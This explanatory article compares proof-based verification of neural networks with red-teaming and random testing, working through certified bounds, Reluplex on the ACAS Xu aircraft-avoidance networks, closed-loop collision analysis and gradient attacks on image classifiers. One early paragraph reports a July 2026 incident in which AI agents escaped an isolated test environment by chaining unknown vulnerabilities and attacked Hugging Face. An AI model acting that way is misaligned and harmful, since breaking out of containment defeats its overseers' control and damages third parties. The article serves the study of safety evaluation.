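# Proof versus search in AI verification: certified bounds and red-teaming compared

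## What it means to prove a system safe rather than search it for failures

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers developed it for computer hardware and ordinary software, and researchers later extended it to neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first such attempt, on networks with one hidden layer, to 2001.

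The usual alternative to proof is testing. Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people or programs look for inputs that make the system fail. Finding one such input shows that the system can fail. A thousand attempts that find none are much weaker evidence that it can't, and how much weaker depends on how the testers chose them. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on this point: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

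Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, use logic to distinguish finding an exploit in a program from proving that it has none. One working exploit is enough to prove that an exploit exists (a Σ₁ statement). Proving that a program has no exploit requires a claim about every possible input (a Π₁ statement), which no finite number of passed tests can establish. Their example is the July 2026 incident in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents escaped by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities.

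Kang and Kim also prove that any search with a budget, however well trained, will return "no exploit" for infinitely many programs that have one. That theorem is about arbitrary programs, but many AI components are simpler. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. For a ReLU network with a bounded set of inputs, a verifier can in principle always determine whether any of those inputs causes a failure, although the problem is NP-complete and the time needed can grow very fast with the network's size.

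### The minimum safety margin

Verification starts from a property, a precise statement of what the system must do for every input in a stated set. For example, a property could require an image classifier to give a photograph's correct label to every image within a small distance of that photograph. One then uses the property to define a safety margin m(x), a number computed from the system's output on input x that is negative exactly when the output violates the property. For the classifier, the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label.

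Requirements with several conditions fit the same form. If the output must meet every condition, the margin is the smallest of the individual margins. If meeting any one condition is enough, the margin is the largest of them. Bunel and colleagues use this to reduce any combination of linear conditions to a single number at the end of the network.

Checking the property then means finding the minimum of m(x) over the input set, which is an optimisation problem. If the minimum is positive, the property holds everywhere in the set. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Authors differ on whether a margin of exactly zero counts as a violation. Only the sign matters, so a verifier can often stop well before computing the exact minimum.

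Running the system on any allowed input gives an upper bound on the minimum, because the worst case is at least as bad as the one observed. An attack searches for inputs that lower this bound. A lower bound comes from a relaxation, an easier problem that includes every behaviour of the real system and usually some it does not have, so that its worst case is at least as bad as the real one. A positive lower bound proves the property, and a negative upper bound refutes it. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, the property is undecided. The gap is the distance between the worst case found by search and the certified bound, which is the proven limit on how badly the system can behave.

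### A network with two ReLUs

Take a network with one input and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The output is 0 while x is negative, rises to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 0.5 after that. You can see from a graph that the minimum is 0. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so its minimum has to be found by calculation.

Interval arithmetic needs the least computation of any method. It tracks only the range of each quantity. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The smallest y compatible with those ranges is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. This bound is valid but pessimistic because interval arithmetic ignores that both ReLUs receive the same x. It combines a value of the first ReLU that requires x to be at most 0 with a value of the second that requires x to be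 1.

A linear relaxation keeps some of that connection. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output a satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These bounds form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. For the second ReLU, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper bound is 0.25(x + 1). Therefore y is at least max(0, x) − 0.25(x + 1), which has a minimum of −0.25 at x = 0.

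*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes a faster variant that leading verifiers use. It replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line αz, whose slope α the verifier can adjust between 0 and 1. Even in this example, the bound on y depends heavily on the slope. Setting α = 0 for the first ReLU gives a bound of −0.5, which is no better than intervals; α = 1 gives −1, which is worse; and α = 0.25 gives −0.25, which is as good as the full triangle.

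At x = 0, the relaxation allows the second ReLU to output 0.25, while the real one outputs 0. This point is a candidate counterexample to any claim that y stays above −0.25. Running the real network at x = 0 shows that the counterexample is spurious, because the violation exists only in the relaxation. Li and colleagues use spurious counterexamples to decide where to refine the calculation, since each marks a place where the relaxation is too loose.

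We can refine the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y = ReLU(x), which is never below 0. If x is greater than 0.5, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The lower bounds for the two cases are 0 and 0.5, so the lower bound for the whole input set is 0. The run at x = 0 gave an upper bound of 0 on the minimum, so the minimum is exactly 0. Branch and bound automates this procedure by splitting a problem into cases, bounding each one, discarding those already proven safe and splitting the rest again. With many inputs, splitting on whether a ReLU is on or off works far better than splitting the input range, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

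Some properties need more of this work than others. The table lists the resulting bounds on the margin for four properties.

| Property | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from linear relaxation | Lower bound after the split | Upper bound from running x = 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y is above −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Intervals prove it |
| y is above −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The relaxation proves it |
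| y is above −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Only the split proves it |
| y is at least 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.45 | −0.2 | −0.2 | The input x = 0 refutes it |

For "y is above −0.1" the margin is y + 0.1. Before the split, the lower bound on the smallest margin is −0.15 and the best upper bound is 0.1, so the property is undecided. More testing would not help, because every input tried will have a margin of at least 0.1, and a tester who sees only such margins can't rule out an untried input that violates the property. For "y is at least 0.2", running the network once on an input where y is below 0.2 disproves the property, with no need for a relaxation.

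A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proven when the property is false. Interval arithmetic is sound because its pessimistic bounds can leave harder properties undecided but never prove a false one. An attack program that reported "safe" whenever it found nothing would be unsound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval arithmetic alone is not complete, but adding splitting makes it complete. This works because a network has finitely many ReLUs, and once the verifier has fixed each of them as on or off, the network is linear and a linear program can find its minimum exactly.

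The qualification "given enough time" matters because every additional ReLU can double the number of cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the tool PyRAT in which its developers claim soundness and completeness for ReLU networks, with the same qualification. A complete verifier that reaches its time limit leaves the property undecided, just as an incomplete one does.

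### Proven optimal and good enough

Optimisation researchers have long dealt with the same distinction. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. The length of any round trip is an upper bound on the shortest length, but proving that no shorter trip exists requires a lower bound from a relaxation. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues note that the classic 1954 study of 49 US cities already presented its round trip and the proof that it was optimal as two separate figures.

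Proof can take far more computation than search. In December 2024 the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. By the next day his search program had found a tour of 15,386,177 seconds, a little over 178 days, and within the week three independent runs had arrived at the same length. The proof that this tour is the shortest possible took until March 2025 and, by the rough estimate in the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, 44 years of processor time spread over many machines. The proof did not change the tour, but it established that none of the other tours, whose number has more than 367,000 digits, is shorter.

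For larger problems, we may never know whether the best solution found is optimal. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, the best known tour of 1,904,711 places around the world is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible one, or about 3,500 kilometres in 7.5 million. Someone shortened the best known tour by 44 metres as recently as October 2025.

A gap of that size wouldn't matter to someone planning a trip. In safety work, the size of the gap matters less than where zero lies relative to the bounds. A wide gap is harmless if both bounds are positive, but even a tiny gap leaves the property undecided if zero falls between them. A salesman who stops searching once he has a good tour walks a little further than necessary, whereas a tester who stops at a good attack underestimates how badly the system can behave.

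### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Between a proof and a failed search lies a third kind of evidence, the statistical guarantee. Testers draw inputs at random from a fixed distribution, count the failures, and compute a limit on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. The standard formula is the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If n independent trials produce k failures, the upper limit U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly γ:

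$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = \gamma$$

The confidence is 1 − γ, so γ = 0.05 gives 95%. With no failures, only one term of the sum remains, so (1 − U)ⁿ = γ and U = 1 − γ^(1/n). *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives this formula for the false alarms of a text detector. For n = 10,000, U is 0.0002995, or about 0.03%. The "rule of three" approximates U as 3/n. Some papers, including *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), use a two-sided version that divides the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. On the same data, it gives an upper limit of about 0.037%.

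A failure rate of 0.03% allows 3,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes every test. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing the same tests.

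The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, the limit would lie at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of failing less than 0.03% of the time. The guarantee fails if testers stop when the results look good instead of fixing the number of trials in advance, or if the trials are not independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the control policies of learning agents, makes its trials independent by drawing a fresh starting state and fresh noise for every run. Test prompts for language models are often not independent, because many are variations on a few templates. By Kaur's correction, 25 variants per template with a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results reduce a test set's effective size to about 29% of its nominal size.

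### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Random testing, even when done perfectly, does not protect against someone who chooses the inputs. Suppose three extra ReLUs with large weights add a narrow dip to the example network, so that y falls below −0.1 only for some values of x between 0.70000 and 0.70001. That interval is five millionths of the input range. Ten thousand uniformly drawn inputs have at least a 95% chance of all missing it, and the resulting bound, a failure rate below 0.03%, will be correct. But an attacker who knows where the dip is can make the network fail on every attempt.

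Kaur makes the general argument that a clean test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption connecting the test distribution to the distribution in use. The system may fail on inputs that almost never appear in testing but make up almost all of real use.

A gradient attack, which follows the slope of the output downhill, would probably also miss the dip, because the output is flat at 0.5 on both sides of it. A complete verifier finds the dip because it has to bound every straight piece of the network, and a network with five ReLUs on a single input has at most six. Li and colleagues note that a verifier using branch and bound cannot discard a case just because an attack on it failed, since a failed attack does not guarantee that the case is safe.

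A search that finds no failures still has some value, but the binomial formula cannot measure it. A good red-teamer chooses each input based on the last answer, so the attempts are not independent. Kaur counts a hundred such probes by one expert as a single trial. However, a guided search can reach failures that random sampling would practically never hit. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers from language models and saw no harmful ones, but a guided search with the same computing budget found some in nearly every setting they tried.

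How strongly a failed search supports a system's safety depends on how often the same search succeeds against systems known to be unsafe and against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign draws a harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it had succeeded against 90% of both, finding nothing would not change the odds. Laboratories could measure the success rate on unsafe models by running their search on one with a known fault, but Kaur writes that almost none report this rate.

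### What every proof is relative to

A proof covers one property, one input set and one mathematical model of the system. If the dip in the example were at x = 1.3, a proof over the range from −1 to 1 would still be correct, but it would not cover an input of 1.3.

The property being proved can be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a large collection of security software that AI coding agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. The proofs showed that the code met its formal specification, but the part that encodes data for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, still had a defect because the specification did not match the published standard. The project relied on ordinary test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications to catch errors that the proofs could not detect.

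Kang and Kim list four places where risk remains after a proof of safety: the verifier, the theory it uses, the definitions, and the model of the deployed system. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* illustrates the last of these with a walking tour of Korean bars. The tour is optimal only for the walking times that a routing program estimated, so a closed footpath could make another route faster. For neural networks, even rounding can create a mismatch between the model and the deployed system. Proofs usually treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds every result. A tool that ignores this rounding can prove a property of the real-number network that the running program violates. PyRAT's developers state that their tool allows for the rounding.

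## Aircraft collision avoidance: a small network checked with an SMT solver

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, a variant of ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that all large commercial aircraft must carry today. Its designers computed the best advice for every combination of sensor readings on a fine grid and stored the results in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. Because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. These networks were an early prototype, but they have become one of the most popular test cases for neural network verification.

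The system chooses among 45 networks according to its previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own aircraft (the ownship), and the speeds of both. Six layers of 50 ReLUs turn these into five scores, and the lowest score determines the advice. The options are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

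Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that simulation could not rule out faults between the simulated points, so they set out to prove ten properties of the networks.

### Two of the ten properties

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. In that situation the network must never advise "clear of conflict". With distance ρ in feet, direction θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds in feet per second, the input set is:

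$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{own} \ge 980,\quad v_{int} \ge 960$$

The safety margin is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores.

Property 8 applies when the previous advice was "weak left" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. The network must then either continue with "weak left" or switch to "clear of conflict". The input set covers intruders behind and to the right, flying in almost the same direction:

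$$0 \le \rho \le 60760,\quad -\pi \le \theta \le -0.75\pi,\quad -0.1 \le \psi \le 0.1,\quad 600 \le v_{own}, v_{int} \le 1200$$

Here the margin is the lowest of the three forbidden scores minus the lower of the two permitted ones.

### How Reluplex works

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. To check a property, Katz and colleagues encode the network, the input set and a violation of the property as one formula. Any solution to the formula is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds.

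Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear problems, to avoid trying most of the roughly 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations of 300 ReLUs. Simplex looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations while keeping every variable within its bounds. It starts with values that satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds, then corrects one variable at a time. Some variables can be changed freely, and the equations determine the others. If one of these dependent variables is out of bounds, simplex rearranges the equations so that it swaps roles with a variable that can still move within its bounds, and then corrects it. If no variable can, the problem has no solution.

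Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The ReLU rule connecting them is not linear, so simplex can't handle it. Reluplex allows the trial values to break this rule temporarily, just as simplex allows them to break bounds. Once all the bounds hold, it picks a ReLU whose two values break the rule and changes one of them so that the rule holds. This repair may push another variable out of bounds, in which case the simplex steps resume.

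Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1.

1. All values start at 0. Since y is below its lower bound, Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so one of them has to rise as well. The first ReLU's output becomes 0.5.
3. The first ReLU's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex repairs it by raising the input to 0.5.
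4. That input is equal to x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex found it without handling the on and off cases of any ReLU separately. It splits the problem into those two cases only when repairs keep failing, after five repairs to the same ReLU.

Reluplex also tightens the bounds on variables as it goes, which often fixes a ReLU without a split. Take the network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), and the property "y is above −0.1", which a linear relaxation could not prove until we split the problem. Reluplex begins by assuming a violation, so y is at most −0.1. The first ReLU's output can't be negative, so the second one's output must be at least 0.1. The second ReLU is therefore on, so x is at least 0.6 and the first ReLU is on too. But when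 both are on, y is 0.5. This contradicts the assumption and proves the property without a split. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest.

Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions about two of the networks in at most 93 seconds. All eight questions had solutions. Five general-purpose solvers had four hours per question, and the best of these, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, answered three. Gurobi ran out of time on every question that required it to split the problem into cases, and answered the others quickly.

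### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One half of the proof is that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. The other half shows that a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

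The proof turns the formula into a network whose inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results. With n clauses, the sum reaches n exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole formula, so asking whether the output can equal n is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

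The inputs must also be prevented from taking values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues try to do this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but the expression equals 0 at x = 0.5, so that value is allowed. The theorem still holds because other constraints work, such as requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0, which it does only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Unless P = NP, no verifier can be fast on every ReLU network. This is a worst-case result, so a network trained to steer aircraft, which was not built to encode a logic problem, may be easier to verify. Even networks that do encode logic problems can be manageable when they are small. The 2025 verification competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved all of them. Another tool, PyRAT, found a counterexample in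 each of the 50 cases that had one but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs. This imbalance is typical of NP-complete problems, because a counterexample is always quick to check, but nobody knows a way to give an equally short proof that none exists.

### What Reluplex proved

The table shows the results for all ten properties. Times are totals over the networks on which Reluplex finished.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
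|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds on 41, undecided on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | False on 35, holds on 1 | 23 hours |
| 3 | For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds on all | 7.8 hours |
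| 4 | For a slower intruder straight ahead and flying away, never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds on all | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | For a near intruder approaching from the left, "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | For an intruder sufficiently far away, "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | Timed out |
| 8 | With large vertical separation after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
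| 9 | For a nearby intruder after "weak right", "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 hours |
| 10 | For a far-away intruder, after an earlier turn, "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, since the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 was a poor specification. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable.

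They also checked local robustness, which means that no change to a particular input, up to a given size, alters the network's decision. The time needed rose steeply with the size of the changes allowed. For one of the five inputs they tried, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and about four hours for 0.1.

The team did all of this in floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could have caused wrong answers.

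### From days to seconds

The 2025 competition reused the ten properties and applied the first four to all 45 networks, which made 186 instances. Each tool had 116 seconds per instance. Three tools solved all 186, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Most instances took a few seconds.

Property 6 had taken Reluplex 50 hours. Going by the order in which Kaulen and colleagues list the results, the tool nnenum took under 5 seconds. Property 7, which Reluplex could not decide, is false. The tool α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 6.4 seconds, nearly all of which was start-up time. Hardware explains some of the improvement, since the competition tools ran on graphics processors or on machines with 64 virtual processors, but a speed-up of tens of thousands of times also needs better algorithms.

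The competition also included SobolBox, a program that looks for violations by sampling inputs and then refining the most extreme ones. It found 43 of the 47 counterexamples, which is a good result for a search, but someone relying on it alone would have missed the other four.

By 2026 the exercise had become a tutorial for users of the engineering program MATLAB, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

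### Collisions that the proofs did not cover

Each of the ten properties is open-loop, meaning that it concerns a single run of a network. In flight, the system runs once a second, the aircraft turns, the readings change and the advice may change with them. Whether the aircraft collide depends on this closed loop, so none of the ten properties is about collisions.

Property 3 shows that a network can be proven to give the required advice even when it comes too late to help much. The intruder is at most 1,800 feet away, and the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. The proof guarantees that the network advises a turn, but no turn at 3 degrees per second could make much difference in that time.

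Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop is safe. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every instruction immediately and exactly. These assumptions favour the system, so if it is not safe under them, it is very unlikely to be safe in real conditions. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

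Their method first rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so one can simply run the network on each, whatever its size or design. It also turns the network back into something like the lookup table it replaced. The method then works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
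2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the turn the ownship was making.
3. Run the networks on the grid points in that earlier region, and keep only the parts where they would really have ordered that turn.
4. Repeat until nothing is left, which proves that no encounter can end in that cell, or until the path reaches a valid starting position, which means that the rounded system can collide.
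5. Replay any such collision on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, make the grid finer and try again.

Bak and Tran prove that this procedure always ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original system. The safety proof does not apply to the original networks, but an aircraft could run the rounded version, so they suggest the approach for certification.

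The attempted proof failed, usually in under a minute, because the method found collisions that also occurred in the original system. In one, a slow ownship starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range but can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix that. In another, more worrying case, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system orders a turn that takes it back into it. In a third, the advice changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and the direction input jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

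They did prove the system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the system can allow a collision. They also proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds when both speeds are fixed, at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. An earlier team had needed 227 hours of processor time for a proof at the same speeds on a simpler relative of ACAS Xu. Someone who saw only the fixed-speed proofs could easily have concluded that the design was safe.

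### Would random simulation have found the collisions?

The original 1.5 million simulations produced collisions in about one encounter in 10,000. But they included sensor noise and imperfect control, so nobody could tell whether the noise or the system caused the collisions. The simulations were meant to compare the number of collisions with and without the system, and a system can reduce that number while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

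Bak and Tran therefore ran new simulations under their own idealised assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million with random starting conditions. They ran 100 batches for aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking. At the same altitude, there were 17 collisions per batch on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With shrinking separation, the average was 0.07 per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had no collisions.

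The simulations were also misleading about when the system fails. Almost all the collisions in them involved a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. When vertical separation was shrinking, the fastest ownship to collide in 150 million simulations was flying at 343 feet per second, but the backward method found a collision at 964. An engineer with only the simulation results might have wrongly concluded that the system was safe for any ownship faster than, say, 500 feet per second.

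### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Most closed-loop tools work forwards from a set of possible states, computing step by step a region that contains every state the system could reach. If that region never touches an unsafe state, the system is safe. The region is a relaxation, and it can become looser with each step because each calculation starts from the previous, already enlarged region.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four such tools performed on 12 benchmark systems with neural network controllers. One of them, CORA, settled 21 of the 23 instances it attempted, most in less than ten seconds, with 14 proofs and 7 violations. But even the largest system, a quadrotor drone, has only 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons, and the proof covers five seconds of flight. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded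 only after its developers shrank each side of the set of starting states to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume.

VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, is the benchmark most similar to ACAS Xu. It has nine networks, each with three inputs and 100 ReLUs. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder's altitude, descending at one of four rates, and must stay at least 100 feet clear of that altitude for ten seconds. Because pilots can respond to the same advice with different accelerations, CORA's developers checked two simplified versions, one with a middling acceleration and one with the worst acceleration at each step. With the middling acceleration, CORA proved that the ownship stays clear at the two slower rates of descent and showed that it does not at the two faster ones. With the worst acceleration, only the slowest descent was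 safe. Each check took less than a quarter of a second, but the developers had to write a special algorithm because CORA does not support this kind of switching between networks.

How a controller was trained can matter as much as its size. For a robot that must steer around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained to be robust. CORA could neither prove nor refute the property for a 40-second spacecraft docking manoeuvre with only four state variables. All the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed region grew too large.

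## Image classifiers: attacks measured against the exact worst case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn one label into another. This research often uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. Each has 10,000 test images. Classifiers for these images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, compared with five for the aircraft networks, but a solver can still compute the exact worst case if the classifier is small. Researchers can then measure how far an attack falls short of that worst case.

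Most of these studies measure how much an image has changed by the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester can fix a limit ε and check whether any image within ε of the original fools the classifier, or look for the smallest change that fools it.

### Two gradient attacks

Both of the standard attacks use the gradient, which tells them how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works with a fixed limit ε:

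1. Start from a random image within ε of the original.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the steps run out, then restart from another random image if time allows.

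The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. It minimises

$$d(x, x') + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\right)$$

where d is the distance between the original image x and the changed image x′, and Z_i is the score for label i. The second term falls to zero once t has the highest score. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms: if it is too small, the attack stays close to the original and never changes the label, and if it is too large, the attack makes a bigger change than it needs. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the attack finds c by binary search and runs a gradient-based optimiser for each value it tries, which makes it powerful but slow.

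Either attack can stop at a local optimum, a point that no small step improves, even if a much better one exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this the main problem with gradient descent and recommend several random starting points. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, the region from which its steps lead to that example. If these basins fill a thousandth of the allowed set, 500 random starts still have a 61% chance of all missing them.

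In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times and found many separate local optima with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. This suggests that one local optimum is usually about as good as another, but ruling out a much better one with a tiny basin requires knowing the true optimum.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack against the proven minimum

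Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex, the solver from the aircraft case, to find the smallest change that would make a classifier mistake one digit for another. Their MNIST classifier had three layers of 24 neurons and classified 97% of images correctly. They tried to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits, which made 90 problems. For each problem, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and then checked with Reluplex whether a smaller change would also work, narrowing the range by binary search until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

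Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 problems. On these, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 and the proven minimums averaged 0.038, or roughly 11 and 10 of the 255 steps between black and white. The average improvement over the attack per problem was 11.6%. The unfinished problems probably include harder ones, since the attack's average change over all 90 was 0.063.

In many cases the attack missed by much more than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below its result. Gradient descent had initially moved away from the best solution. When Carlini and colleagues first took a small step towards the known minimum, gradient descent found it, but random steps did not help much. An attacker without the solver's answer would not have known which way to step.

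They also tested adversarial training, in which developers attack a network during training and train it on the resulting adversarial examples. On the 35 problems that Reluplex finished for both networks, training with the PGD attack raised the average minimum distance to an adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these minimums are proven, no future attack can undo that improvement for these images, even if it works differently from PGD. However, the minimum became smaller in 7 of the 35 problems, by 12.8% on average.

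### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

Reluplex had trouble with 72 neurons. Tjeng and colleagues handled far larger networks with mixed-integer programming, which solves linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z, output a and known bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u is positive, they add a binary variable b and four constraints:

$$a \ge 0,\qquad a \ge z,\qquad a \le u\,b,\qquad a \le z - l(1-b),\qquad b \in \{0,1\}$$

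If b = 0, the third constraint forces a to be 0, so the ReLU is off. If b = 1, the fourth forces a to equal z, so the ReLU is on. The encoding is exact, so every solution corresponds to a real run of the network.

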